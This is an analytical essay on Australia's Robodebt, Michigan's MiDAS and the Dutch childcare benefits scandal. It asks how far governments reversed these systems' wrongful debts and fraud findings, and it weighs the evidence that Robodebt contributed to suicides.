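# Can automated welfare failures be undone? Reversed systems and irreversible harm in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

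## What were these systems, and what would it mean to reverse them?

In three episodes that peaked in the 2010s, public authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people who had claimed benefits. Computer systems did part of the work in each case, and nearly all of it in Michigan. The Australian scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, raised debts against current and former social security recipients between 2015 and 2019. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration stopped parents' childcare allowance on suspicion of fraud and reclaimed what it had already paid, often for a whole year at a time. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse claimants of fraud from 2013 to 2015.

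Governments eventually stopped or changed all three systems, cancelled many of the decisions and repaid much of the money. Someone could use this record to argue that handing public decisions to machines is reversible in general, even when it goes badly. A machine might make wrong decisions for years, in tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but once courts and journalists notice, the government can switch it off, cancel the debts and send refunds. On this argument, governments can delegate first and correct later, because they risk at most a period of error and the expense of correcting it.

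The facts in this argument are mostly sound, but the word "reversible" is ambiguous. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement for Robodebt's victims. He opened his reasons in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) by observing that the court proceedings had ended the scheme's financial consequences, while "the suffering that has been produced is immeasurable and ongoing". Both can be true only if undoing a scheme means more than one thing.

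### Robodebt: a year's wages divided by 26

Australia pays social security fortnightly, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients therefore report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the service through which the Department of Human Services paid benefits. The Australian Taxation Office holds a total for the whole financial year, and even an accurate total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, traces the failure to this mismatch between fortnightly and yearly records.

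The department had compared the two sets of records since 1991. For most of that time, a discrepancy only started an inquiry, in which an officer reviewed the file, obtained records from the employer and decided whether the person had been overpaid. The department reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year of data. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a cheaper procedure, and in the budget that followed the government promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from this and related measures. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), in which Justice Murphy approved an earlier settlement, describes how the procedure worked.

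1. Software took a person's wages from the tax office's records, spread them evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. This is income averaging.
2. Where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, the system sent a letter. The person had to confirm or correct the figures by a set date, or the department would rely on the tax office's.
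3. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the software treated the even spread as what the person had really earned and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.
4. A second letter announced a debt and mentioned the right to a review.
5. If the person did not pay in time, the department could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, or go to court.

An invented claimant, Maria, shows what step 3 does. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job. For the other 13, she lives on benefit and truthfully reports zero earnings. The tax office has only her total for the year, A$26,000. Step 3 divides that total by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefit.

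The size of the debt depends on the income test. Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules had more steps). Maria earned nothing, so she was entitled to the A$600 she received. With the imaginary earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$150. The difference of A$450 a fortnight adds up to a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

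More accurate dates from Maria's employer might have prevented the error. The department often spread wages over the employment period the employer had declared. If hers had declared exactly the 13 fortnights she worked, the software would have placed A$2,000 in each of those and nothing in the rest. But the declared period might not match the weeks a person had actually worked, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. Even correct dates would not have been enough for everyone. Justice Murphy pointed out that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent jobs, so their pay varies from one fortnight to the next even while they are employed.

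Maria could in principle answer the first letter with payslips, but she now had to prove that she owed nothing, whereas the department had previously had to prove that a debt existed. The earnings in question could be up to five years old, and nobody had warned her to keep the evidence. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, from the campaign group Self Employed Australia, reproduces the inquiry's account of the other changes. A debt could now bring an automatic penalty of 10 per cent, which would raise Maria's to A$6,435. People still on benefit had 28 days to agree a repayment arrangement before deductions from their payments began. Debt collectors pursued those who did not respond. The department also sent garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money, and a computer generated the vast majority of them.

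The department wanted to reduce its staff's involvement and preferably eliminate it. In January 2017, a Centrelink employee alleged that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence a person or employer had already supplied. But Robodebt changed over time. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from the department's successor, Services Australia, lists four versions under different names from early 2015 to late 2019, the first called a "manual intervention process", and notes that averaging produced only some of the debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) adds that the department paused the online version in January 2017 to fix problems and later resumed it.

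The main effect of automation was to increase the number of interventions. Whiteford, citing a Senate inquiry, reports that "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in the financial year 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in the next. The department had reason to expect many inaccurate debts at that scale. According to the Royal Commission's reading of the pilot, 60 per cent of the planned interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they would be based on averaging.

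### Why the totals for Robodebt differ

Newspapers, ministers and courts have put the number of people affected by Robodebt at from under 400,000 to well over 600,000, mostly because they counted different groups. Justice Murphy's judgment contains the figures needed to distinguish those groups.

| People (approximate) | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 648,000 | Everyone in the class action |
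| 433,000 | People with debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging |
| 394,000 | People due a share of the 2021 settlement |
| 381,000 | People from whom the government recovered money on averaged debts |
| 202,000 | Class members due nothing from the 2021 settlement, because their final debts rested on payslips, bank statements and the like |

Subtracting the last group from the first leaves 446,000 people, close to the 450,000 given in AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The 13,000 or so people who make up the difference between 446,000 and 433,000 seem to be those who paid an averaged debt that the department later recalculated from better evidence.

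A commonly repeated total of 526,000 does not match any group in the court's count, and neither does the "more than 500,000 victims" that Albanese cited as prime minister in his July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Any total that high must include people without an averaged debt, perhaps those who sent in their payslips and then received a debt that the payslips supported, or those who got a letter but no debt. Whether to call them victims is a matter of judgement. Someone who spent weeks hunting for five-year-old payslips under threat of a debt may well feel like one. Justice Murphy nevertheless thought the legal claims of the 202,000 were weak, because their final debts were based on accurate information.

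The most useful figure for the question of reversal is 433,000, the number of people whose debts had no proper legal basis. The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion against them, about A$4,100 each on average, and recovered roughly A$751 million from the 381,000 who paid, a little under A$2,000 each. Larger numbers sometimes count files rather than people. The original plan covered 866,857 instances of possible overpayment, and one person could account for several.

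### MiDAS: an accusation without an accuser

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. The state's auditor general found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency then hired private technology firms to build software that would check eligibility and intercept fraud, as Carr describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

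Claimants who later sued in federal court described how the software accused people of fraud. It compared what a person had told the agency with wage records and other information from employers. A mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, sent to the person's online account with the agency. Many of these people had stopped drawing benefits long before and no longer checked the account. They had ten days to reply. If they did not reply, and after some replies too, the software entered a finding of fraud without an official having to review the case first.

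The claimants also described what they called income spreading, which is the same as income averaging. The software spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and counted it as fraud if the person had reported no income for some week in that period. In Michigan, it would have counted Maria's same honest report of zero income as fraud.

An accusation of fraud is more serious than a claim of debt because it alleges that a person meant to deceive, not just that they received too much. A difference between two databases is not evidence of intent. Besides repaying the benefit, a person could face a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, so US$1,000 of disputed benefit could become a demand for US$5,000 before interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds. Carr writes that when people contested the fraud findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency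 nor the state could produce evidence to support those findings.

Carr, relying on press reports, says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate of up to 93 per cent. That rate may be the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The class action settled in 2024 had only about 3,000 members.

### The Netherlands: all or nothing

Dutch parents have been able to claim childcare allowance since 2005. The Tax and Customs Administration awards and pays the allowance, and demands it back (a "clawback") if it decides that a parent was not entitled to it. The fullest official account of how clawbacks went wrong is the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry that heard ministers and senior officials under oath.

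Much of the trouble began with the statute. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and whose judicial division is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended adding a hardship clause to the draft general law on means-tested benefits, so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined. The committee described its reasoning as, in effect, that an administration handling so many payments should "operate like a machine". Parliament passed the law without the clause. Until 2011, the computer system was so inadequate that officials could check claims only after awarding benefits, in some cases as long as five years later.

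A family could come under suspicion through its childcare provider or through software. When the tax administration suspected a childminding agency or nursery of fraud, it stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning, and investigated them individually only later. From 2013 a special team pursued such cases. Officials called the approach "80/20" and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents. The software was a risk-classification model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored applications on several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and passed suspect ones to officials, who could ask for more documents. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had involved discriminatory processing at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

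If officials found an error, such as a missing document or a parent's failure to pay their own contribution in full, they set the allowance at zero and claimed all of it back. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the allowance covers €9,000 and the parent the remaining €1,000, but the parent can document paying only €800 of that share. A proportionate correction would pay 90 per cent of the €9,800 in documented costs, or €8,820, and reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay €9,000, fifty times as much.

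The tax administration denied a personal repayment plan to any parent it thought had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, and it reached that conclusion readily. These parents had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €375 a month on a debt of €9,000, even though they had already needed help with childcare costs. Those who could not keep up risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home.

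The courts could have stopped this but for years did not. The committee wrote that administrative judges applied the legislation even more harshly than the law required, until the Council of State ended the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019. The department also had a financial incentive. It received €25 million for additional checks on the understanding that it would earn the sum back every year by reducing incorrect awards, and its management ran the organisation on that basis until 2019.

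The number of known victims grew over time. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report, which first made the affair widely visible, covered 232 families in a single fraud case. Menno Snel, who became the responsible state secretary (a junior minister) that October, at first thought the case was isolated. After the government opened a compensation scheme, tens of thousands of families qualified.

### How much of this was the machine?

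Of the three systems, MiDAS came closest to making decisions itself. It could take a case from the first mismatch to a finding of fraud without human involvement. In Australia, software found the discrepancies, did the calculations, wrote the letters and triggered most of the seizures. But the decisive error was treating a yearly average as proof of fortnightly income, a policy that officials chose and that clerks could have applied by hand with the same results. The Dutch model selected some of the applications for scrutiny, but people made the decisions that ruined families, under a law that parliament had passed and judges upheld.

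It is unclear how many of the Dutch victims first came to officials' attention through the risk model. The parliamentary committee's terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality, and its account deals mainly with the group-wise stops, in which officials suspected the provider. The model may have done considerable harm by determining whom officials looked at. But switching it off would not have helped a parent already under investigation, because the all-or-nothing rule and the refusal of payment plans did not depend on it.

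None of the three systems was a modern AI model. The Dutch one came closest because it learned from examples, while Robodebt mostly did division and subtraction. The damage they caused therefore cannot count as damage by artificial intelligence in any strong sense. Success in stopping them is also weak evidence about systems that an administration has built its daily work around, because a form letter and a sum are about as easy to withdraw as any automated system could be. The cases do provide a large body of evidence on what happened to people after a government handed a decision to an automated system, got it wrong and tried to take it back.

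### Four things that can be reversed

Suppose the first letter about Maria's A$6,435 debt goes to an old address. She learns of the debt when the department takes A$1,900 from her tax refund. She borrows the other A$4,535 at high interest to stop the debt collector's calls, falls behind on her rent and loses her flat. She spends most of a year on her sister's sofa, drops out of a nursing course because she can no longer get to it, and stops opening her post.

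Now the government ends the scheme. This is withdrawal of authority, which removes the system's power to decide, either by switching it off or by requiring a human decision. It protects people who have not yet had a letter, but it doesn't change Maria's situation, since her debt is already recorded and the money is gone.

Cancellation means annulling an individual decision. Somebody has to find Maria's file among hundreds of thousands, establish that her debt rested on averaging and set it to zero. Officially, she is then no longer someone who took money she was not entitled to. Cancellation can come before withdrawal. If Maria had appealed early and won, a tribunal would have cancelled her debt while the system went on making the same error for other people. A government can also withdraw a system and leave its past decisions in place.

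Repayment returns the money taken under a cancelled decision. Maria receives A$6,435, perhaps three years after she lost it. The department now considers the account balanced, but the repayment does not fully compensate Maria, because she has paid interest on her loan in the meantime and the money would have been worth far more to her in the month her rent was due.

Restoration requires more than any of these. It means putting a person back where she would have been without the wrong decision. Some of Maria's losses can be restored, at least in principle. The government can compensate her for the interest, a college can offer her a new place, and she can find another flat, though not the old one if somebody else now lives there. Nobody can give back the year she spent on the sofa. Irreversible harm is a loss that no later act can restore, whatever anyone pays for it, and Maria's lost year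 is a mild example. If she had taken her own life, the government could still have done the first three things in full, with the refund going to her estate.

People who argue for delegating first and correcting later cite withdrawn systems, cancelled debts and repaid money as evidence. They conclude that a government risks at most a period of error and a bill, which is true only if restoration generally follows or if the losses that can't be restored are small. Governments can count cancelled debts and refunds, but restoration is much harder to measure because it means comparing Maria's life with the one she would have had if the letter had never come. She had already lost her job by then, and she might have lost the flat anyway. Most people who claim benefits are already in some difficulty, so attributing an eviction, a bankruptcy or a death to one of these systems requires evidence that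 the demand for money caused it.

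## What was undone when the systems were stopped?

Governments undid a great deal. Australia gave up A$1.763 billion in averaged debts and, within about four months of starting refunds, returned most of what it had collected. Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 fraud cases and reversed most of the findings. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit disputes abandoned the interpretation of the law behind the all-or-nothing clawbacks, and the government suspended recovery in every benefit case. These reversals are among the best examples for the argument that governments can delegate first and correct later.

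### Australia: from one debt to 470,000

On 19 November 2019, the Department of Human Services emailed its staff that it would "no longer raise a debt" based only on its own averaging of tax office data. From then on, the department would look for more evidence even if the person did not reply. The New Daily (2019), which published parts of the email, reported that the government also froze recovery of existing debts while it reviewed them. The software could still find discrepancies, but it no longer had the authority to create a debt from a discrepancy and an average alone.

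The government wound back the scheme two weeks before the Federal Court was due to consider it, in a test case Victoria Legal Aid was running for a woman named Deanna Amato (Victoria Legal Aid, *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt*, 2019). Lawyers filed the class action on the day of the email. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission later called that day's announcement "the beginning of the end for the scheme".

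Eight days after the email, the government consented to declarations in Amato's case that its demand was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the debt. The declarations covered only her debt, but hundreds of thousands of others had the same defect. When the government filed its defence to the class action in February 2020, it did not dispute that averaging provided no legal basis for a debt.

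For several months, the government accepted in court that averaged debts were invalid but still refused to accept that it had to return the money. According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, the government argued that some of the people who had paid really had been overpaid, even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully, and that it could therefore keep their money.

The government never formally abandoned that argument, but it changed its policy. On 29 May 2020, Stuart Robert, the minister for government services, announced that the government would refund every repayment on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, along with any interest charges and recovery fees. SBS's *Federal government to repay 470,000 wrongly issued robodebts worth $720 million* put the number of debts at about 470,000, more than the 433,000 people affected, because some people had more than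 one. On 1 July, the government added that it would reduce unpaid debts to zero. Refunds began on 27 July. By the time the parties settled the class action in November, the government had refunded A$707.9 million of the roughly A$751 million it had recovered, or 94 per cent.

The refunds were fast partly because the government decided which debts to refund by how it had calculated them, not by what each person had really earned in each fortnight. Checking those earnings would have taken much longer, because it would have meant asking again for old payslips that many people had been unable to find. Some people who really had been overpaid probably got their money back too.

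The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about federal agencies, monitored how the department identified and corrected the debts, and reported continuing problems to a Senate committee in its *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*. By September 2023, only a small number of former customers still had to update their details before Services Australia could pay them, according to its *Information about Robodebt* (2023).

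The cancellations also have a firm legal basis. When he approved the 2021 settlement, Justice Murphy declared that decisions based solely on averaged tax data were invalid for the whole class. In June 2026, Justice Beach set aside Murphy's approval to allow a larger settlement, but the Federal Court of Australia's orders left the declarations in place.

Sorting debts by method also limited who benefited. If the department had first averaged someone's income and then recalculated the debt from payslips, the recalculated debt stood. Someone who had paid more than the new amount could recover only the difference. Services Australia still expects people to repay debts it raised using other income information.

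### Michigan: the findings took longer to undo than the software

In August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself and began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. It settled the federal lawsuit over the system about a year and a half later.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), published by the Michigan agency, describes the settlement as codifying reforms the agency had already made. Several terms address specific faults in the old procedure. The agency would send fraud findings by post as well as by email, so that people who no longer checked their online accounts might see them. It would obtain wage records that let it assign earnings to particular weeks, which removes the reason for income spreading. It would also delay collection while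 an appeal against a fraud finding was pending.

None of this cancelled the findings that MiDAS had already made. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, was still losing a quarter of his pay to the agency in early 2017. On 11 January, a federal judge ordered the state to suspend all collection against thousands of workers accused of fraud. The agency took US$212.57 from Doss on 17 January, US$196.91 the following week and US$196.36 on 3 February, the day after the settlement. By then it had taken more than US$14,000 from him, Bridge Michigan reported. The software had not been able to issue fraud findings for 17 months, but payroll deductions based on its earlier findings continued.

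Cancelling those accusations required a review of the files. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes the 93 per cent error rate to an initial state review. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports the results of the full review, which the agency announced in August 2017. The agency had examined 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. If that rate applies to all the cases, it cancelled about 53,000 accusations. The article does not separate cases that the software decided alone from any in which staff took part, so the number of accusations made by software alone that were cancelled may be lower.

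The refunds came to US$20.8 million, a little over US$400 for each person in the review. That is far less than Doss lost. The total could still be right, since the agency may have collected nothing from many of the people it accused, and it upheld some of the findings. But Democrats in the state legislature complained that there was "little transparency" about how the agency had calculated it. They also objected that the refunds left out further losses from late fees and court charges. Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* later reported that the state had paid back the money it took but had resisted paying further damages for years.

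Michigan's agency stopped its computer system from making automatic fraud findings but kept using the rest of it. About a decade later, Carr writes, the agency was still preparing a replacement for 2025. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that an authority can't withdraw a bad function from a system it depends on.

### The Netherlands: the same statute, read differently

The main change in the Netherlands came from two rulings by the Council of State on 23 October 2019. Although Parliament had not changed the relevant wording of the law, the Council now held that it allowed the tax administration to award an allowance in proportion to the childcare costs a parent had paid. It also required officials to consider whether the consequences of a decision were out of proportion to its purpose.

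The Council said it changed its mind because of the severe financial consequences for families. Marseille, a law professor who testified to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, thought this reasoning partly wrong. He argued that, on the childcare law itself, the Council should have admitted that its earlier interpretation was mistaken. This matters for cancellation because, if that interpretation was mistaken, the decisions that relied on it were wrong when officials made them. The Council instead left the tax administration to decide what to do about past cases.

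Recovery stopped soon afterwards. On 4 November, three members of parliament called for an immediate halt to recovery in cases connected with the special anti-fraud team. Menno Snel, the state secretary, went further and suspended current recovery orders in every benefit case. He later testified that he had needed pressure from parliament to do it. A decree of 25 December made proportionate awards the new rule. In February 2020, the tax administration switched off its fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a database in which officials recorded people they suspected.

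Separately from the blacklist, the tax administration had since 2012 labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which denied them a personal repayment plan. In December 2020, Snel's successor, Alexandra van Huffelen, told parliament that 94 per cent of the labels in a random sample could no longer stand. If the sample was representative, between about 23,500 and 33,000 people had been labelled without a proper basis. Some of them may still have acted wrongly, because a label also failed if officials had not properly recorded their reason or explained it to the parent.

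The debts were harder to deal with than the labels. An official memorandum of November 2019 proposed dropping 93,000 old claims so that people could start afresh. The claims were worth up to €192 million, including about €142 million for childcare allowance. Snel did not know whether the proposal had reached him. In 2021 the government decided to cancel the debts that recognised victims owed to public bodies, but parents first had to come forward and have their cases assessed.

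The Dutch state could pay quickly when it knew exactly whom to pay. An advisory committee reported on 14 November 2019 on CAF 11, the fraud case that the National Ombudsman had first brought to light. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 parents in the case had received compensation. The committee's formula started from the allowance that officials had taken away, added about a quarter and then added a further sum for each half-year of delay. Because the payments combined repayment with compensation, they do not provide a total for principal that can be compared with Australia's A$751 million.

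### Did the reversal last?

Two later episodes in Australia and one in Michigan look at first as though the government cancelled debts under pressure, then returned to the same practice a few years later.

The largest concerns income apportionment, which resembles the averaging used in Robodebt but starts from payslips and spreads earnings over a pay period instead of up to a year. Suppose a payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, and only the last seven fall in the benefit fortnight that an official is checking. The official divides A$1,400 by 14 to get A$100 a day, then counts seven days' pay, A$700, towards that fortnight. If the person worked only in the first week, the correct figure is zero, because all the pay was earned in the previous fortnight. The method has made income A$700 too high in the fortnight being checked and A$700 too low in the one before.

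The law allowed officials to spread income within a single benefit fortnight but not across two. The agencies had misunderstood this rule since at least 2003 and probably since the 1990s. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee reported the agencies' estimate that spreading income across fortnights might have affected around 5.5 million past debts, more than ten times as many as Robodebt. People had already repaid about 97 per cent of these debts in full, and some 148,000 remained outstanding.

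The government's response was nearly the opposite of its response to Robodebt. It considered waiving or recalculating all potentially affected debts, according to its own impact analysis, published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2025). Instead, it asked parliament to make the past calculations valid. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), which is now law, covers benefits from July 1991 to 6 December 2020. The impact analysis described the practical effect on individuals as minimal because the law would "simply confirm an existing debt amount".

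There was a case for treating these debts differently. Apportionment used evidence of a person's earnings in a particular pay period, and its errors made some debts too large and others too small. In the agencies' sample, between 35 and 40 per cent of people would have owed slightly more under a different calculation. Nobody could tell which debts were affected without reviewing each one by hand, and the average debt was 19 years old.

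People can apply for a one-off payment for each affected debt until 29 January 2027, or a year later in special circumstances (Department of Social Services, *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*). But the payment does not cancel the debt, and Services Australia may ask the person to start repaying it again (Department of Social Services fact sheet, 2026).

Apportionment was a separate practice that predated Robodebt. The new law expressly excludes the averaging of tax office data from its protection, so Robodebt's cancellations still stand. But the episode weakens the expectation that a government will cancel debts once it knows they were unlawful. In this case, cancellation was impractical and political pressure was weaker than over Robodebt, and parliament changed the law to make the debts lawful.

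It also casts some doubt on the debts that Robodebt's reversal did not cancel. The 202,000 class members left out of the 2021 settlement mostly had debts based on payslips and similar records, and officials routinely apportioned income from payslips in those years. Some of those debts may therefore have been unlawful for a different reason, which parliament has since removed.

The second episode is closer to a repetition. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, requires jobseekers to complete tasks such as applications and interviews to receive benefits. It allows payments to be suspended, reduced or cancelled if they persistently fail to do so. A law passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel their payments. Yet computers continued to cancel payments automatically, affecting 964 people between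 April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises its main finding, that the payment cancellations were not lawful. Parliament had withdrawn the authority for automated cancellations, but the agencies failed to update the system for more than two years.

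This was a different system from Robodebt and affected far fewer people. But the fault matters more than you would expect from its scale, because a law that requires human decisions protects nobody until someone changes the software. Losing a benefit may also harm a person with no other income more than a debt they can repay in instalments.

The agencies eventually stopped reducing and cancelling payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which shares responsibility for the framework with Services Australia, said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that reductions and cancellations would not resume until it could show that the process was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how the agencies were remedying the cancellations. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*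 (2025) said that the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

In a later Michigan case, *Saunders v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sued over the agency's attempts to take back pandemic-era benefits, including collection before it had heard their appeals. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) describes the allegation as improper clawbacks without notice. The US$55 million settlement affected more than 23,000 workers with claims filed since March 2020, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The judge who approved it also ended an order that had paused collection of certain overpayments.

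In 2017 the agency promised to delay collection during appeals against findings of fraud, whereas the *Saunders* settlement concerned overpayments more generally. The agency may have kept its promise and still taken money too early from people it had not accused of fraud. A settlement is also not a court's finding that the agency broke the law. *Saunders* is therefore weak evidence that the MiDAS reversal failed. Automatic fraud findings did not return, although the agency later faced a similar complaint about how it collected money.

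In all three places, the practice that caused the scandal did not resume. The table below covers only those practices, and "complete" allows for a few unclaimed refunds.

| Country | Withdrawal of authority | Cancellation | Repayment of principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | **Complete.** The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. | **Complete** for averaged debts. Debts recalculated from other evidence stood. | **Complete.** The government had refunded 94 per cent by November 2020 and continued afterwards. |
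| Michigan | **Complete.** The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015. | **Complete.** The agency reviewed 62,784 cases and reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. | **Complete** by the state's account, at US$20.8 million, though it explained little about the total. |
| Netherlands | **Complete.** The Council of State ended the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019, and the blacklist closed in February 2020. | **Partial.** Parents had to come forward, and officials assessed them case by case. | **Partial.** Payments depended on the same assessments and combined principal with compensation. |

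## How strong is the evidence linking Robodebt to suicides?

Refunds and court declarations came too late for people who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Their deaths are the clearest irreversible harm in the Australian case. Public discussion often merges three claims that need different evidence: that the scheme contributed to particular deaths, that it raised the suicide rate, and that ministers and officials knew of deaths and did not review the scheme.

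There is good evidence that Robodebt contributed to particular deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a debt notice can matter a great deal without being the only one. The evidence of what officials knew is even stronger. Nobody appears to have measured Robodebt's effect on the suicide rate.

### The deaths the Royal Commission described

The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 links three deaths to the scheme. Rhys Cauzzo, 28, died in January 2017 while Centrelink was pursuing him for debts. Jarrad Madgwick, 22, died in May 2019. Their mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, gave evidence. The third person is unnamed. *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, McCutchan's fact-check for RMIT University, quotes the Commission as saying that this third death "appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter" issued in 2017.

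News reports that mention two deaths seem to count only the sons of the mothers who testified. Reports of "at least three", such as BBC's *Robodebt*, also count the unnamed person, and three is the better count.

A discrepancy letter was the first letter in the procedure and did not yet demand money, so the unnamed person may have died before there was any debt to cancel.

The Commission wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, used similar words in the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* describes the finding more cautiously, as evidence that the scheme's impact was a factor in at least three suicides. The cautious version is easier to defend because the Commission was investigating a government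 programme, whereas a coroner would concentrate on one person's death and normally consider their medical history and other troubles in detail.

The mothers' evidence still deserves a lot of weight, because they knew their sons well and could describe what happened around the time of the notices. Its main weakness is that bereaved people look for an explanation afterwards, and a threatening letter from the government is an obvious one. Riotact reported that Taren Preston, a former Centrelink social worker, told the Commission she had dealt in a single day with ten people who were openly contemplating suicide because of a Robodebt notice. These people were still alive and gave their own reasons at the time. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it, so Preston's evidence can't be used to estimate the number of deaths, but it makes the families' accounts much harder to dismiss as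 hindsight.

Research on debt and suicide also makes those accounts more plausible. Studies in several countries have found that people with debts they cannot manage are more likely than others to think about suicide and to die by it. Some of that association arises because illness, job loss or the end of a relationship can lead to both debt and despair. Most of the research also concerns money that people had borrowed. Robodebt instead required people to disprove debts they often did not recognise, which could be more or less distressing, depending on the person. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that the scheme's flawed method had worsened the risk factors for suicide. The research supports that general conclusion, but it can't establish what happened in any one person's life.

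The Commission said it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", though it gave no estimate. Its confidence was reasonable. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, it heard from 115 witnesses and considered 1,092 submissions, while the government had raised averaged debts against about 433,000 people. Many bereaved families would not have known about a debt notice, or would not have wanted to discuss it at a public inquiry. In 2020 Rachel Siewert, then a Greens senator, said that at least five families believed a debt notice had contributed to a relative's suicide. She was relaying what people had told her office, and some of those families may be among those the Commission described.

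Justice Beach went further in June 2026. In his Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the new settlement, he referred to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, but he gave no number. He was explaining why a settlement both sides had agreed to should include bereaved relatives, so nobody had contested the cause of any individual death before him. The government had settled without admitting liability.

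The settlement may eventually produce a better count. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) requires bereaved claimants to show that an averaged debt "materially contributed" to the death. The debt need not be the only cause. The administrator decides whether it contributed on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The judgment projects that the administrator will finish paying individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028.

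Even then, the number of successful claims would be a minimum. To claim, a relative must have been close to the person who died, developed a recognised psychiatric illness to which the death contributed, and registered by a deadline in 2026. Someone who died without close family, or whose relatives grieved without becoming ill, would not appear in those claims. The person's estate can separately claim funeral expenses under the same test of contribution, which might add a few more cases.

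### Jarrad Madgwick

Kath Madgwick writes in a petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims* (2026), that her son Jarrad received notice of a debt on 30 May 2019 and took his own life within hours. She says she found him on 3 June, reported his death and disputed the debt, and that the minister then directed officials to waive it, which they did on 4 June.

She adds that the department also raised the debt on 4 June, after the authorities had received confirmation of Jarrad's death. It seems odd that the department would raise a debt five days after notifying him of it on 30 May. Perhaps it had calculated the debt by then but not yet formally entered it.

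The government waived Jarrad's debt, giving up the right to collect it without accepting that the decision was wrong, as a cancellation would have done. That distinction made no difference to Jarrad, and neither did how quickly the debt was dropped. It lasted five days, if his mother's dates are right, while most people with averaged debts waited months or years for the government to drop theirs.

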